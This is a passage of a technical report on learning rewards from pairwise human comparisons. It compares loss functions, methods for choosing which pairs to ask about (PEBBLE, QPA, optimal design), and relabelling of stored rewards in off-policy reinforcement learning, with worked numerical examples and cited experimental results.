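The distances between rewards also matter when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, however long training runs. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to e to the power of reward/λ. If λ is 0.25, the final policy chooses X over Y 98% of the time with the first reward model in the example, but only 52% with the second. Multiplying the second model's rewards by 50 would correct this prompt, but it would also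 multiply the differences on other prompts by 50. In the Pythia experiments, more accurate reward models typically kept the policy closer to its starting point for the same gain in true reward.

Sun and colleagues' argument therefore holds when the reward model only selects from a list of finished answers, where Razin and colleagues agree that perfect accuracy is always optimal. It doesn't hold for policy-gradient training. However, Razin and colleagues' results aren't evidence for the logistic loss in particular. The true reward had a lower variance than the learned ones, so estimating people's reward differences correctly doesn't guarantee fast training.

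### Hinge and squared losses

Other losses also depend only on the difference d but penalise it differently. The *hinge loss* is the larger of 0 and m − d, so it is zero once the preferred item leads by at least the margin m. *APRIL* uses a loss of this kind. A squared loss, (d − m)², penalises any departure from the margin, including a larger lead. In the table, the margin is 1, and a negative weight means that training reduces the difference.

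| Difference d | Logistic: loss, weight | Hinge: loss, weight | Squared: loss, weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13, 0.12 | 0, 0 | 1, −2 |
| 0 | 0.69, 0.50 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| −2 | 2.13, 0.88 | 3, 1 | 9, 6 |

With the squared loss, a single careless answer can have a very large influence because its weight has no upper limit. But neither the squared loss nor the hinge loss makes rewards grow endlessly when the data are separable. For the three clips A, B and C, the hinge loss is already zero when A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1. The squared loss is lowest when both leads are two-thirds, a compromise between leads of 1 for neighbouring clips and a lead of 1 for A over C.

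The losses also lead to different rewards from the same percentages. Minimising the average loss for a single pair gives the following difference in reward.

| Share of people who prefer A to B | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 or more | 1 |

The hinge loss gives the same reward difference for a slight majority as for a large one, so it discards information about the strength of the preference. The squared loss gives a difference of 2p − 1, where p is the share who prefer A. This amounts to assuming that the probability of preferring an item rises linearly with the difference in reward. Replacing the logistic loss with the squared loss therefore also changes the link function, perhaps without the designer intending it.

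*Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a family of reward models for language models. It uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss but also reports experiments with a hinge loss, a squared loss with a margin, a Bradley-Terry loss with an adjustable temperature, and the focal loss, which gives extra weight to examples that are hard for the model.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Testing whether the logistic loss does better than predicting ratings requires both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides both. People rated two answers to a prompt for helpfulness and other qualities on five-point scales, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Removing pairs on which people disagreed too much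 left 7,118.

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these judgements with four losses. The first was the squared error in predicting the helpfulness rating. The second was the plain logistic loss, which does not depend on how much better the preferred answer was. The other two use the strength of the preference, m, scored as 1, 2 or 3. The margin version, −ln σ(d − m), subtracts m from the difference d before applying the logistic function σ. The scaled version, −m ln σ(d), multiplies the loss by m, as if the comparison appeared m times in the data. For a "much better" judgement (m = 3) and a difference of 2, the gradient weight is 0.73 with the margin version and 0.36 with the scaled one, compared with 0.12 for the plain loss.

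The results are from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that test whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. In the last column, training started from the model already trained to predict ratings.

| Loss | Starting from Llama | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on ratings | 93.0 | |
| Logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistic with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
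| Scaled logistic | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the judgements. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and the scaled loss is too small to decide between them. The plain logistic loss was 1.5 points behind ratings on average, but it also had less information. The difference varied widely by task. The plain logistic loss scored higher than ratings on mathematics and programming (97.9 against 95.8) but lower on difficult chat questions (80.3 against 84.2).

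The combination did best, which suggests that the two kinds of judgement contain different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But people made the comparisons immediately after rating both answers, so the comparisons were not independent of the ratings. Like Sun and colleagues' experiments, the test is also limited because RewardBench checks only the order of the answers, not the distances between them, which affect policy-gradient training.

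A practical advantage of the ratings model is that its outputs typically stay within the 0-to-4 scale, so a designer can discard every answer below a chosen grade. The best Bradley-Terry model's rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Part of that range may come from a final step in which Wang and colleagues extrapolated the change in the network's weights. This step raised the model's RewardBench score to 94.1.

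### A fixed scale learned from comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes how to get bounded rewards from comparisons alone. A language model estimates the probability of each rating from 1 to 9 for an answer, using its next-token probabilities for those digits. The probability that one answer beats another is the probability that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the preferred answer, and the final reward is the average rating.

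For example, suppose the preferred answer is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the other a 6 or a 7. The preferred answer has the higher rating in three of the four combinations, so its chance of winning is 75% and the loss is 0.29. If training separates the two sets of ratings completely, the loss reaches zero, so separable data can't push the rewards beyond the scale.

The continuous version of this method becomes the Bradley-Terry model when each answer's quality follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. The version with nine ratings treats ties differently. In the example, both answers get a 7 in one combination out of four, and the formula counts this as a failure to predict the preference, so the probabilities of the two possible preferences add up to 75% instead of 100%. The ratings can still rank answers well, but the formula isn't a proper model of people who always have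 to choose.

Replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered benchmark results by 1.1% to 2.1%. A smaller model trained on role-playing conversations scored 63.5 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, 64.2 with a margin added and 64.3 with the ordinal method, so adding the margin removed most of the ordinal method's small advantage.

Comparisons still don't determine what a score of 7 means. To tie scores to absolute quality, the researchers labelled answers as good, normal or bad and trained the model to place them in the top, middle or bottom third of the scale. This raised the role-playing score to 65.4 and, on RewardBench, reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. The labels are coarse scores, so the improvement depends on information that the comparisons didn't contain.

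### What follows from the data and what follows from the link

If each behaviour has one reward and only the gap between two rewards affects the choice, a loss based on that gap uses everything a comparison can reveal, so a loss on differences follows from the data. The classifier and the nine-point scale also assign a level to each reward, but that level comes from how people's comparisons were paired or from the designer's choice of scale.

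Maximum likelihood gives the logistic loss only if the link is assumed to be logistic. With the Thurstone model, it gives a different loss, whose penalty for badly wrong predictions grows roughly with the square of the difference instead of in proportion to it. Similarly, squared error is the maximum likelihood choice for scores only if the errors in people's ratings are normally distributed with equal spread. A designer who uses the logistic loss without believing in the logistic link is following custom. This does little harm when the reward model only ranks finished answers, but in policy-gradient training the assumed link can change both how fast the agent learns and which policy it ends up with.

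## Choosing which pairs to ask about

Someone has to choose which pairs people will judge before a loss function can turn their answers into rewards. An Atari run in the 2017 system was long enough to cut into two million clips, which form about two trillion possible pairs, and people judged 5,500 of those pairs.

### How much one answer can tell

A choice between two clips has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one *bit*, the information in the toss of a fair coin. It carries less if the reward model can already predict it. When the model is rightly 95% sure of the choice, the answer provides only 0.29 bits on average. A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, though errors reduce this.

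Comparisons also give the designer more questions to choose from. With 1,000 clips, the designer can ask for 1,000 scores or 499,500 comparisons. Many of these comparisons provide almost no information because the answer is easy to guess, as when one clip shows a robot walking and the other shows it lying on its back.

When the answers are perfect, choosing pairs carefully can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Putting 100 clips in order takes at least 525 comparisons, because there are about 2⁵²⁵ possible orders and each answer can at best halve the number that remain. Merge sort, a standard method that uses earlier answers to choose each pair, never needs more than 573. Choosing pairs at random would take about 4,900 of the 4,950 possible pairs on average, because only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours in the ranking comes first.

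This argument is weaker when people sometimes pick the worse clip, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two clips are. Comparisons between clips that aren't neighbours then also help to place them.

### The comparison graph

A *comparison graph* has a dot for each clip and a line between any two clips that someone has compared. The graph has to be connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any clip to any other. Otherwise the scores in each separate part are shifted by their own unknown constant, and scores from different parts can't be compared. This condition is easy to break by accident. In 2014, Shah and colleagues could not include the task of judging ages from photographs in their estimates because its comparison graph was not connected.

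Some connected graphs lead to much larger errors than others. Shah and colleagues (2015) assume that the designer fixes the pairs in advance and spreads *n* comparisons evenly over them. With *d* items, the worst-case squared error, summed over all items, is at best proportional to *d*²/*n*. Comparing every pair achieves this rate, and so does a star, in which every other item is compared with the same central item. A chain, in which each item is compared only with the next one, has an error between *d*³/*n* and *d*⁴/*n*. The same range applies to a barbell, in which every pair is compared within each of two groups but only one pair links the groups.

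The barbell does badly because some errors barely show up in the data. If the estimated rewards for one whole group are too high by 1, only comparisons of the linking pair can reveal it. Shah and colleagues measure this weakness with a matrix called the graph Laplacian. For each comparison, let *x* be a list with 1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The Laplacian is the average over all comparisons of *xx*ᵀ, the table of products of the entries of *x*. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. The second smallest, λ₂, measures how visible the hardest error to detect is, apart from such a constant shift. The upper bound on the total error is proportional to *d*/(λ₂*n*).

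The following table shows how much the shape affects the error when people find all the clips about equally good. The figures come from the standard large-sample error formula, with the same number of comparisons for every shape.

| Shape of the graph | Error relative to comparing every pair, 10 clips | The same, 100 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Barbell | 2.5 | 14 |
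| Chain | 3.7 | 34 |

A star, in which every other clip is compared with one central clip, is nearly as good as comparing every pair, but only if the central clip is of middling quality. If it is far worse than the others, the others win every time and the answers don't distinguish between them. *APRIL*, which compares each new trajectory with the best so far, produces a star while the best trajectory stays the same and a chain when each new one beats the last.

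Comparing every pair of 100 clips just once also takes 4,950 answers. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a graph in which each item is compared with only a few others but every large group is well linked to the rest. An expander that compares each clip with four others has only 200 pairs, and the error still shrinks at the best rate.

In deep reinforcement learning, most clips appear in only one query, so the graph splits into thousands of separate pairs. The reward network links these pairs by giving similar behaviour similar rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as the robot's speed and height, then *x* becomes the difference between two clips' features. These differences have to cover every direction in which the features can vary. If the two clips in each query differ in speed but never in height, the answers can't show how much height matters,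 however many there are.

### Four acquisition rules

Most acquisition rules use the current reward model to estimate which pair's label would be most informative. They differ in how they define uncertainty.

*Answer entropy* is the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the person's answer. If the model gives a probability p that the person prefers the first clip, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5, so choosing the pairs with the highest entropy means choosing those with p closest to 0.5.

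*Ensemble disagreement* is the variance of the predictions of several reward models. Christiano and colleagues used this rule with three models.

*Mutual information* is how much the answer is expected to reveal about which model is right. It equals the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. This difference is the uncertainty that better knowledge of the reward would remove.

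The table applies these three rules to four pairs, treating the three models as equally likely to be right.

| Predictions of the three models | Entropy of the average | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 5%, 50%, 95% | 1.00 bit | 0.135 | 0.48 bits |
| 30%, 50%, 70% | 1.00 bit | 0.027 | 0.08 bits |
| 1%, 1%, 25% | 0.44 bits | 0.013 | 0.11 bits |

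When all three models predict a 50% chance that the person will prefer the first clip, as they would if the two clips were identical, the answer is as unpredictable as possible but doesn't help identify which model is right. When the predictions are 5%, 50% and 95%, the average is still 50%, so the entropy is the same, but the pair is worth asking about. If the person prefers the first clip, the model that predicted 95% becomes 19 times as likely as the one that predicted 5%.

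Disagreement and mutual information can also rank pairs differently. If three models predict 30%, 50% and 70%, their variance is higher than if they predict 1%, 1% and 25%, but the second set has more mutual information. If the person picks the clip that two models gave a 1% chance, both models are almost certainly wrong.

*Optimal design* comes from the statistics of experiments and works without an ensemble. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with *x* the difference in features between the two clips. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison contributes a Fisher information of

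p(1 − p) *xx*ᵀ,

which measures how precisely the answer pins down the weights. The designer adds up these matrices over all queries and picks the pairs that make the total as large as possible, often by maximising its determinant. If each clip has its own separate feature and all answers are close to 50%, the total is proportional to the graph Laplacian, so the results on graph shapes are a special case.

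The factor p(1 − p) is larger for close calls, while *xx*ᵀ is larger for clips that differ a lot. With a single feature, the information is greatest when the rewards differ by about 2.4, which means that people prefer the better clip 92% of the time. A rule based on answer entropy would instead choose two clips that are almost the same.

With several features, the choice of pair also depends on how much information earlier answers have given about each feature's weight. Suppose the total information so far is 20 for the weight on speed and 1 for the weight on height. A pair that differs by 2 in speed, with an 88% chance of one answer, adds 0.42 to the 20 and raises the determinant by 2%. A pair that differs by 1 in height, with even odds, adds 0.25 to the 1 and raises the determinant by 25%, so the design selects the height pair.

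None of these rules measures whether the answer would improve the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues say they would ideally choose queries by expected value of information, and call their disagreement rule a crude approximation. In *PEBBLE*, which presents a later system for training robots from comparisons, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) explain that nobody computes this value exactly because it would require predicting, for each possible query, how the agent would behave after training on the answer.

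### Tests against random selection

Christiano and colleagues tested disagreement sampling by replacing it with random selection. They used 700 simulated answers per robot task and averaged the results over five runs; for each Atari game, they used 5,500 answers and three runs. Disagreement sampling did worse than random selection on some tasks. They published the results only as learning curves, so the typical size of the difference is hard to state. They estimated disagreement from three models, which is a small sample.

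PEBBLE compared random selection with two uncertainty rules, disagreement and answer entropy, on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. Both rules beat random selection over ten runs. On the simpler Walker and Cheetah robots, neither rule improved on random selection. Lee and colleagues note that Ibarz and colleagues had found something similar in earlier experiments.

PEBBLE also changes the clips that the rule can choose from. An untrained robot only twitches and falls, so even the best available pair may be uninformative. Before the first query, PEBBLE rewards the robot for reaching states far from those it has already visited. Adding this stage to a version of the 2017 system improved its results on Quadruped and Walker. Using the full PEBBLE system, a person taught the one-legged robot to do a backflip in 50 queries, compared with 900 in 2017. PEBBLE also uses a different optimiser,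 so this reduction can't be due to the query rule alone.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared six rules on Quadruped, with ten runs for each. Three were the rules from PEBBLE. The fourth was a coverage rule, which spreads out its picks so that every candidate is close to a chosen query, and the other two combined coverage with disagreement and with entropy. Disagreement and entropy on their own did best. Coverage was no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

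In B-Pref's tests with a simulated teacher that declares a tie when two clips are about equally good, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but still led to better agents. A tie is informative if the reward model wasn't sure that the two clips were equal. But the simulated teacher recognised ties perfectly, whereas a person who sees two similar clips may guess. In that case, a rule that favours closely matched pairs collects the least reliable answers.

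Lee and colleagues also compared asking for comparisons at a steady rate with asking for more at the beginning, as Christiano and colleagues did, and with asking for more towards the end. In most environments, neither alternative did much better than the steady rate.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the modest gains. A query can improve the reward model overall without helping the agent if it concerns behaviour the agent no longer produces. For example, a robot that can already walk gains little from a comparison of two ways of lying on the floor.

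The first evidence for this came from a small task in which an agent crosses a square from one corner towards the opposite one. The agent had only eight queries, each comparing clips of five steps. Random and disagreement sampling both tended to pick clips from places that the current policy hardly visited. The agent learned faster when the queries used recent clips instead. Random sampling from the larger pool also did worse, so the advantage came from the choice of pool.

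The remedy is to keep only the latest trajectories in the pool and pick pairs from them at random. On most tasks, the pool held the last 10 trajectories, compared with 100 for PEBBLE. The table below shows average returns over five runs for the full method, called QPA, when a program answered the queries using the true reward. The last column is for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task and number of queries | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
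|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking, 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running, 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking, 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing, 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

The table overstates the effect of the query rule, because QPA also trains the agent more often on recent experience and cuts each judged pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips to get more training data. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues added only the query rule to PEBBLE, and the learning curves still improved considerably on three tasks, including walking with Walker. The results on Quadruped are less certain, because returns varied by about 300 between runs for both methods.

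Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Suppose the learned reward has an average error of ε over the situations the current policy visits, and the optimiser's estimate of long-term value adds an error of α. The total error in the value of the policy's actions is then at most ε/(1 − γ) + α, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this is 100ε + α. Errors in the reward for situations the policy never reaches don't appear in the bound.

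But the bound concerns the value of the current policy. To improve, an agent also has to judge behaviour it doesn't yet produce, and a reward model trained only on recent clips may be badly wrong about that behaviour. Hu and colleagues tested this by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the larger pool, and performance fell. However, old clips mostly show what the agent did when it was worse, so they aren't a good source of new behaviour.

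Two papers from 2025 describe more direct ways to find new behaviour. Driss and colleagues train a population of different agents instead of one, so that the queries contain behaviour a single agent would not have tried. This also makes the clips easier to tell apart, which matters when people make mistakes on similar ones. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that explores with randomly perturbed rewards, collects a batch of trajectory pairs, and uses optimal design to choose which ones to show. They prove guarantees on how well the resulting policy performs. Using batches also lets several people answer at once.

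Queries become misaligned with the current policy when a system draws them from stored old behaviour, not because they are comparisons. PEBBLE does this, and keeps the store so that its optimiser can reuse experience. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods don't have the problem, because they ask about behaviour the current policy has just produced. The 2017 system used on-policy optimisers, so its mixed results need another explanation.

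### Comparing answers to different prompts

For a language model, the usual pool consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, so 1,000 prompts with two answers each give only 1,000 pairs. Allowing comparisons across prompts raises the number to 1,999,000. It can also join the separate parts of the comparison graph, so that the unknown constant is the same for every prompt.

Policy training doesn't need those constants, but comparisons across prompts can still help it because prompts share features. If a model's two answers to each prompt are nearly the same, *x* is small and no same-prompt pair contains much information. An accurate answer to one prompt and an inaccurate answer to another differ much more, and comparing them shows how much accuracy is worth.

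Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested this idea in *Reviving the Classics*. They treat the last layer of a reward network as a weighted sum of features and choose pairs by their Fisher information. In their account, the best data cover the range of answers while keeping the differences in reward moderate, which fits the 92% figure above. They report that allowing comparisons across prompts made labelling considerably more efficient.

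People comparing answers to different prompts may not judge them by quality. Someone choosing between a good poem and an adequate piece of code may simply prefer poems. That preference does no harm to training if it only adds a constant to the reward of every answer to the same prompt, but a network can also learn it as a preference for features such as length or rhyme, which vary between those answers. Comparisons of robot clips that start in different states have the same problem.

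### How selection can change the fitted reward

The choice of pairs affects only how precise the estimated rewards are, unless the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, in which case the choice can also change which behaviour is estimated to be best.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A. With all pairs equally common, the fitted reward puts B first, because B beats C every time. An entropy rule would soon stop asking about B and C, since the model can predict the result, and would ask about A against B and A against C instead. A wins 60% of the time in both pairs, so once these queries dominate the data, the fitted reward puts A first, even though people's opinions haven't changed.

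Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the fitted reward follows the Borda count, but their result assumes random pairs, so it no longer holds under active selection. Active selection affects the classifier proposed by Sun and colleagues even more, because that classifier ignores which opponent each answer faced. A rule that matches every answer with an equally good opponent would push all the win rates towards 50% and leave the classifier with little to learn. A designer who expects people to disagree may therefore want to keep some random pairs, if only to check whether the actively chosen ones have changed the ranking.

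### Do comparisons require active selection?

Pairwise comparisons require only that the chosen pairs link everything whose rewards the designer needs to compare. Random selection usually meets this requirement. For 100 separate clips, 350 random pairs form a connected graph about nine times in ten. With many more comparisons, random pairs come close to covering every pair equally, and no other fixed design can beat equal coverage by more than a constant factor.

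The evidence therefore favours active selection when the task is hard and the pool contains useful behaviour, as on Quadruped, but not on Walker or Cheetah. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, choosing pairs at random from recent behaviour worked better than choosing them by disagreement from a larger pool, so a designer with limited time should probably improve the pool before refining the rule. Disagreement also requires several reward models, which takes a lot of compute when each is a large language model. The three models and ten candidates per query in the 2017 rule are conventions.

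Much of this would be the same if people scored clips instead of comparing them. The designer would still have more clips than people have time to judge, and researchers were already using active selection with scores before 2017. Christiano and colleagues describe their selection rule as similar to one by Daniel and colleagues (2014), whose robot learned to grasp objects from an expert's ratings of single attempts.

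Disagreement and mutual information work with scores almost unchanged. For example, a designer can request a score for the clip on which the reward models' predictions differ most. Answer entropy works better with scores than with comparisons if the scoring errors have the same spread for every clip. The uncertainty about a score is then smallest when all the models agree, which avoids the problem with comparisons, where the rule can select a pair of identical clips even though the answer would be uninformative.

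Optimal design changes more when comparisons replace scores. With scores and constant noise, the information from one answer depends only on the clip's features, so the designer can plan every question before anyone has answered. With comparisons, it also depends on p, the probability that the person prefers one clip to the other, which the designer doesn't know until people have answered some questions. This is a reason to choose comparisons step by step. It comes from having only two possible answers, so it would apply equally if someone judged one clip at a time as "good" or "bad".

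The comparison graph doesn't matter when people score clips on a common scale, because the scale already links the clips. If they instead score the difference between two clips, the graph matters again, and Shah and colleagues prove that the error then depends on the same Laplacian. Ordinary scores also need links if some judges are stricter than others. If two judges have no clips in common, the designer can't tell whether low scores come from a strict judge or a bad batch of clips.

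## Policy gradient or off-policy learning when the reward keeps changing

Each batch of answers changes the reward model, so the agent's reward changes while the agent is still learning from it. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their reason for using policy gradients. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues later explained why such changes cause trouble for off-policy methods. Put together, the argument has four premises:

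1. The designer has to turn comparisons into a learned reward before an agent can train on them.
2. The designer has to refit that reward as the agent reaches new behaviour.
3. Experience stored before a refit carries outdated rewards.
4. Off-policy methods reuse stored experience, while policy-gradient methods mostly discard it.

The conclusion is that the designer should use a policy-gradient method.

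The next section covers optimisers that work without a learned reward. For optimisers that use one, none of the other three premises is about comparisons. Christiano and colleagues cite Ho and Ermon's 2016 work on imitation learning as their successful precedent, and there the changing reward came from demonstrations.

Policy gradient methods also needed adjusting for the changing reward. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, which normally keeps the agent trying a variety of actions. With a changing reward, the agent may have stopped exploring by the time the reward model improves. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable actions, but changed no other optimiser setting. On Atari, they also trained the reward model for 200 passes over the first comparisons before the agent started learning, because an agent that follows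 an untrained reward model may settle permanently on a bad policy.

### Collecting every comparison at the start

Refitting is needed because one early round of comparisons is not always enough. In the 2017 test where all the comparisons were gathered at the beginning, training sometimes produced the Pong player that avoided losing points but never scored.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent visiting different situations as it learns. An untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so its clips presumably show many missed balls and very few winning shots. A reward model can predict every comparison of such clips correctly without having learned anything about scoring.

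The test shows that clips of an untrained agent are a poor basis for a reward, but not that every reward needs refitting. One round of comparisons may be enough if the initial clips already include good behaviour.

The 2017 reward also changed more slowly as training went on. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate of questions each time training time doubled, so each doubling added about the same number of answers, which made up a shrinking share of the data.

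### How an old reward misleads the critic

PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method with two main networks. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the long-term reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The agent stores its experience in a *replay buffer* as transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and a reward r. Training repeatedly draws random transitions from the buffer and adjusts the critic to reduce

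(Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′))².

The critic learns to predict r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, including a bonus for unpredictable actions. The actor shifts towards actions with a high predicted value.

Suppose the walking robot once lunged forward from an upright position. The reward model had seen mostly clips of falls at the time and gave the lunge a reward of 0.9. People have since preferred steady steps to lunges, and the current reward model gives the same lunge 0.1. If the next state has a value of 8 and γ is 0.99, the critic's target is as follows.

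| Reward used for the stored lunge | Critic's target |
|---|---|
| Old reward, 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.82 |
| Current reward, 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.02 |

If a steady step from the same position is worth 8.4, the actor favours the lunge under the old reward but the step under the current one. The outdated transition distorts the critic's estimates each time training draws it from the buffer. A policy-gradient method would have discarded that transition long before.

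However, of the four stored items, only the reward is out of date. The robot's starting position, its lunge and its resulting position are still accurate. A designer who still has the states and actions can run them through the current reward model and replace the old reward of 0.9 with 0.1. This is called *relabelling*, and it means that outdated rewards alone are not a reason to choose policy gradients.

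Relabelling doesn't update the critic. The value of 8 for the next state also comes from training on old rewards, and the critic needs many more updates to correct it. A2C has the same problem because it also uses a learned estimate of future reward.

### PEBBLE step by step

PEBBLE starts with the exploration stage described in the last section, which needs no human answers. For the first 10,000 time steps, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in the buffer.

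The main loop then runs as follows:

1. Every 20,000 time steps on the locomotion tasks, or about 20 episodes, the system shows the teacher a batch of pairs. With a total budget of 1,400 queries on Walker, each batch has 140.
2. It adds the answers to all the earlier ones and trains three reward networks on them with the logistic loss.
3. It recomputes the reward of every transition in the buffer with the new reward model.
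4. The agent goes on acting, stores its new transitions with current rewards, and trains its actor and critic on random batches from the whole buffer.

The third step, relabelling, also makes the early exploration useful for learning the task. Those transitions entered the buffer with rewards for novelty, and relabelling replaces these with rewards for walking. An on-policy method can start from the policy learned during exploration, but it can't reuse the recorded transitions.

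Relabelling predates PEBBLE. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents with a version of DQN, an off-policy method that learns action values. Their buffer contained no rewards. The system computed each reward from the stored observation when needed, so the rewards could not go out of date. Older reward models still affected sampling, because the system drew transitions more often if the critic had predicted them badly when they were last used, and it did not recompute those errors after refitting the reward model.

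*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to compare the results of different traffic-signal policies. The system uses DQN and relabels its whole replay buffer every time it updates the reward model.

### Results with and without relabelling

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 system that uses the newer on-policy optimiser PPO. A program that knew the true reward answered the queries, and each result is an average of ten runs. On Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 queries. Measuring each system against its own optimiser is fairer than comparing the two directly, because SAC usually needs less experience than PPO whatever the source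 of the reward.

PEBBLE also had the advantage of early exploration. In the B-Pref tests, Lee and colleagues gave both systems this exploration stage and the same disagreement rule for choosing queries. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, and its lead was especially large in tasks where a robot arm handled objects. Both systems often did badly when the simulated teacher made mistakes.

In a separate test on Quadruped, Lee and colleagues started with the off-policy system without relabelling or early exploration, then added each in turn. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly. Adding exploration sped up learning further and raised final performance. Outdated rewards therefore do harm an off-policy agent, as the 2017 argument implies, but the designer can correct them by relabelling and keep off-policy learning. The published curves cover only one task, so the size of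 the benefit on other tasks is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues argue that on-policy methods need to ask the teacher more questions because they need more experience. This is probably because an agent that learns slowly uses more of its questions on poor behaviour. The problem matters less if the designer can run a fast simulator and wait to ask until the agent has improved.

Whether PEBBLE matches training on the true reward depends on the query budget. It matched SAC on all six robot-arm tasks, but the budgets ranged from 2,500 queries for the easiest tasks to 50,000 for the hardest. At four seconds per answer, 50,000 queries would take a person more than 55 hours. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) report that with only a few hundred queries on one complex arm task, PEBBLE succeeded about half the time, while their own system succeeded nearly every time. SURF draws extra pairs of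 clips from the replay buffer and labels them with the reward model's prediction when the model's confidence is at least 99%, or 99.9% on some tasks. It also crops the clips to make slightly different training examples.

PEBBLE also tested human feedback, which its own researchers gave. An agent trained on the benchmark's handwritten reward achieved the maximum score on Walker while using only one leg. With 200 human answers, PEBBLE taught the robot to walk on both legs.

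### Scores would change the reward too

The argument for policy gradients would also apply if a designer collected scores instead of comparisons during training, as in the 2017 test that fitted the reward model to exact clip totals. The reward model would still change with each batch and leave outdated rewards in the buffer.

Stored experience can become outdated even without human feedback. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) covers off-policy agents whose environment changes while they learn, for example when a robot's movements start to have different effects. Relabelling rewards isn't enough here, because the stored next states are wrong as well. The method measures how much each change affects the stored transitions and adjusts how often training uses them. On four simulated robot tasks, it improved results by 11.5% over the best existing way of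 choosing stored experience. An agent trained from human feedback faces an easier version of this problem, since the designer knows exactly when the reward changed and can compute the new one.

Comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point, so a refit may raise every reward by 0.5 without changing any predicted preference. Transitions stored after the refit then carry an extra 0.5, which makes the agent's recent behaviour look better than its earlier behaviour. Feedback given as scores limits this drift because it ties the reward to a fixed level. The scale can move too, because the logistic loss tends to enlarge reward differences as training continues. Ibarz and colleagues reset the mean and spread of the rewards every 100,000 steps, while PEBBLE limits the network's outputs to between −1 and 1. Relabelling removes any remaining mismatch in the buffer, since every stored reward then comes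 from the same model.

Using policy gradients with a changing reward is therefore graded as customary in this report. Some correction of the old rewards is necessary if the reward changes during training and the agent reuses old experience, but learning from comparisons doesn't itself cause the reward to change or the agent to reuse experience.

### Turning comparisons into ordinary rewards

The experiments involve only a few optimisers. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove a more general result: under certain conditions, any reinforcement learning algorithm can work with comparisons if something between the algorithm and the person converts the comparisons into rewards.

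One method keeps a fixed reference trajectory and the set of all reward functions that still fit people's past comparisons. When the learning algorithm requests a reward for a new trajectory, the method checks how much the remaining functions disagree. If they all put the new trajectory between 2.0 and 2.1 above the reference, the method returns a value in that range without asking anyone. If they range from −1 to 3, people compare the two trajectories many times. If they prefer the new one 73% of the time, the logistic link gives a reward difference of 1. The method returns that number and drops the reward functions that fit it badly.

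The algorithm then needs as many episodes as it would with ordinary rewards. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on the number of episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is at most proportional to

d²/(α²g²),

where d measures how complex the possible reward functions are, g is the error in the reward that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences.

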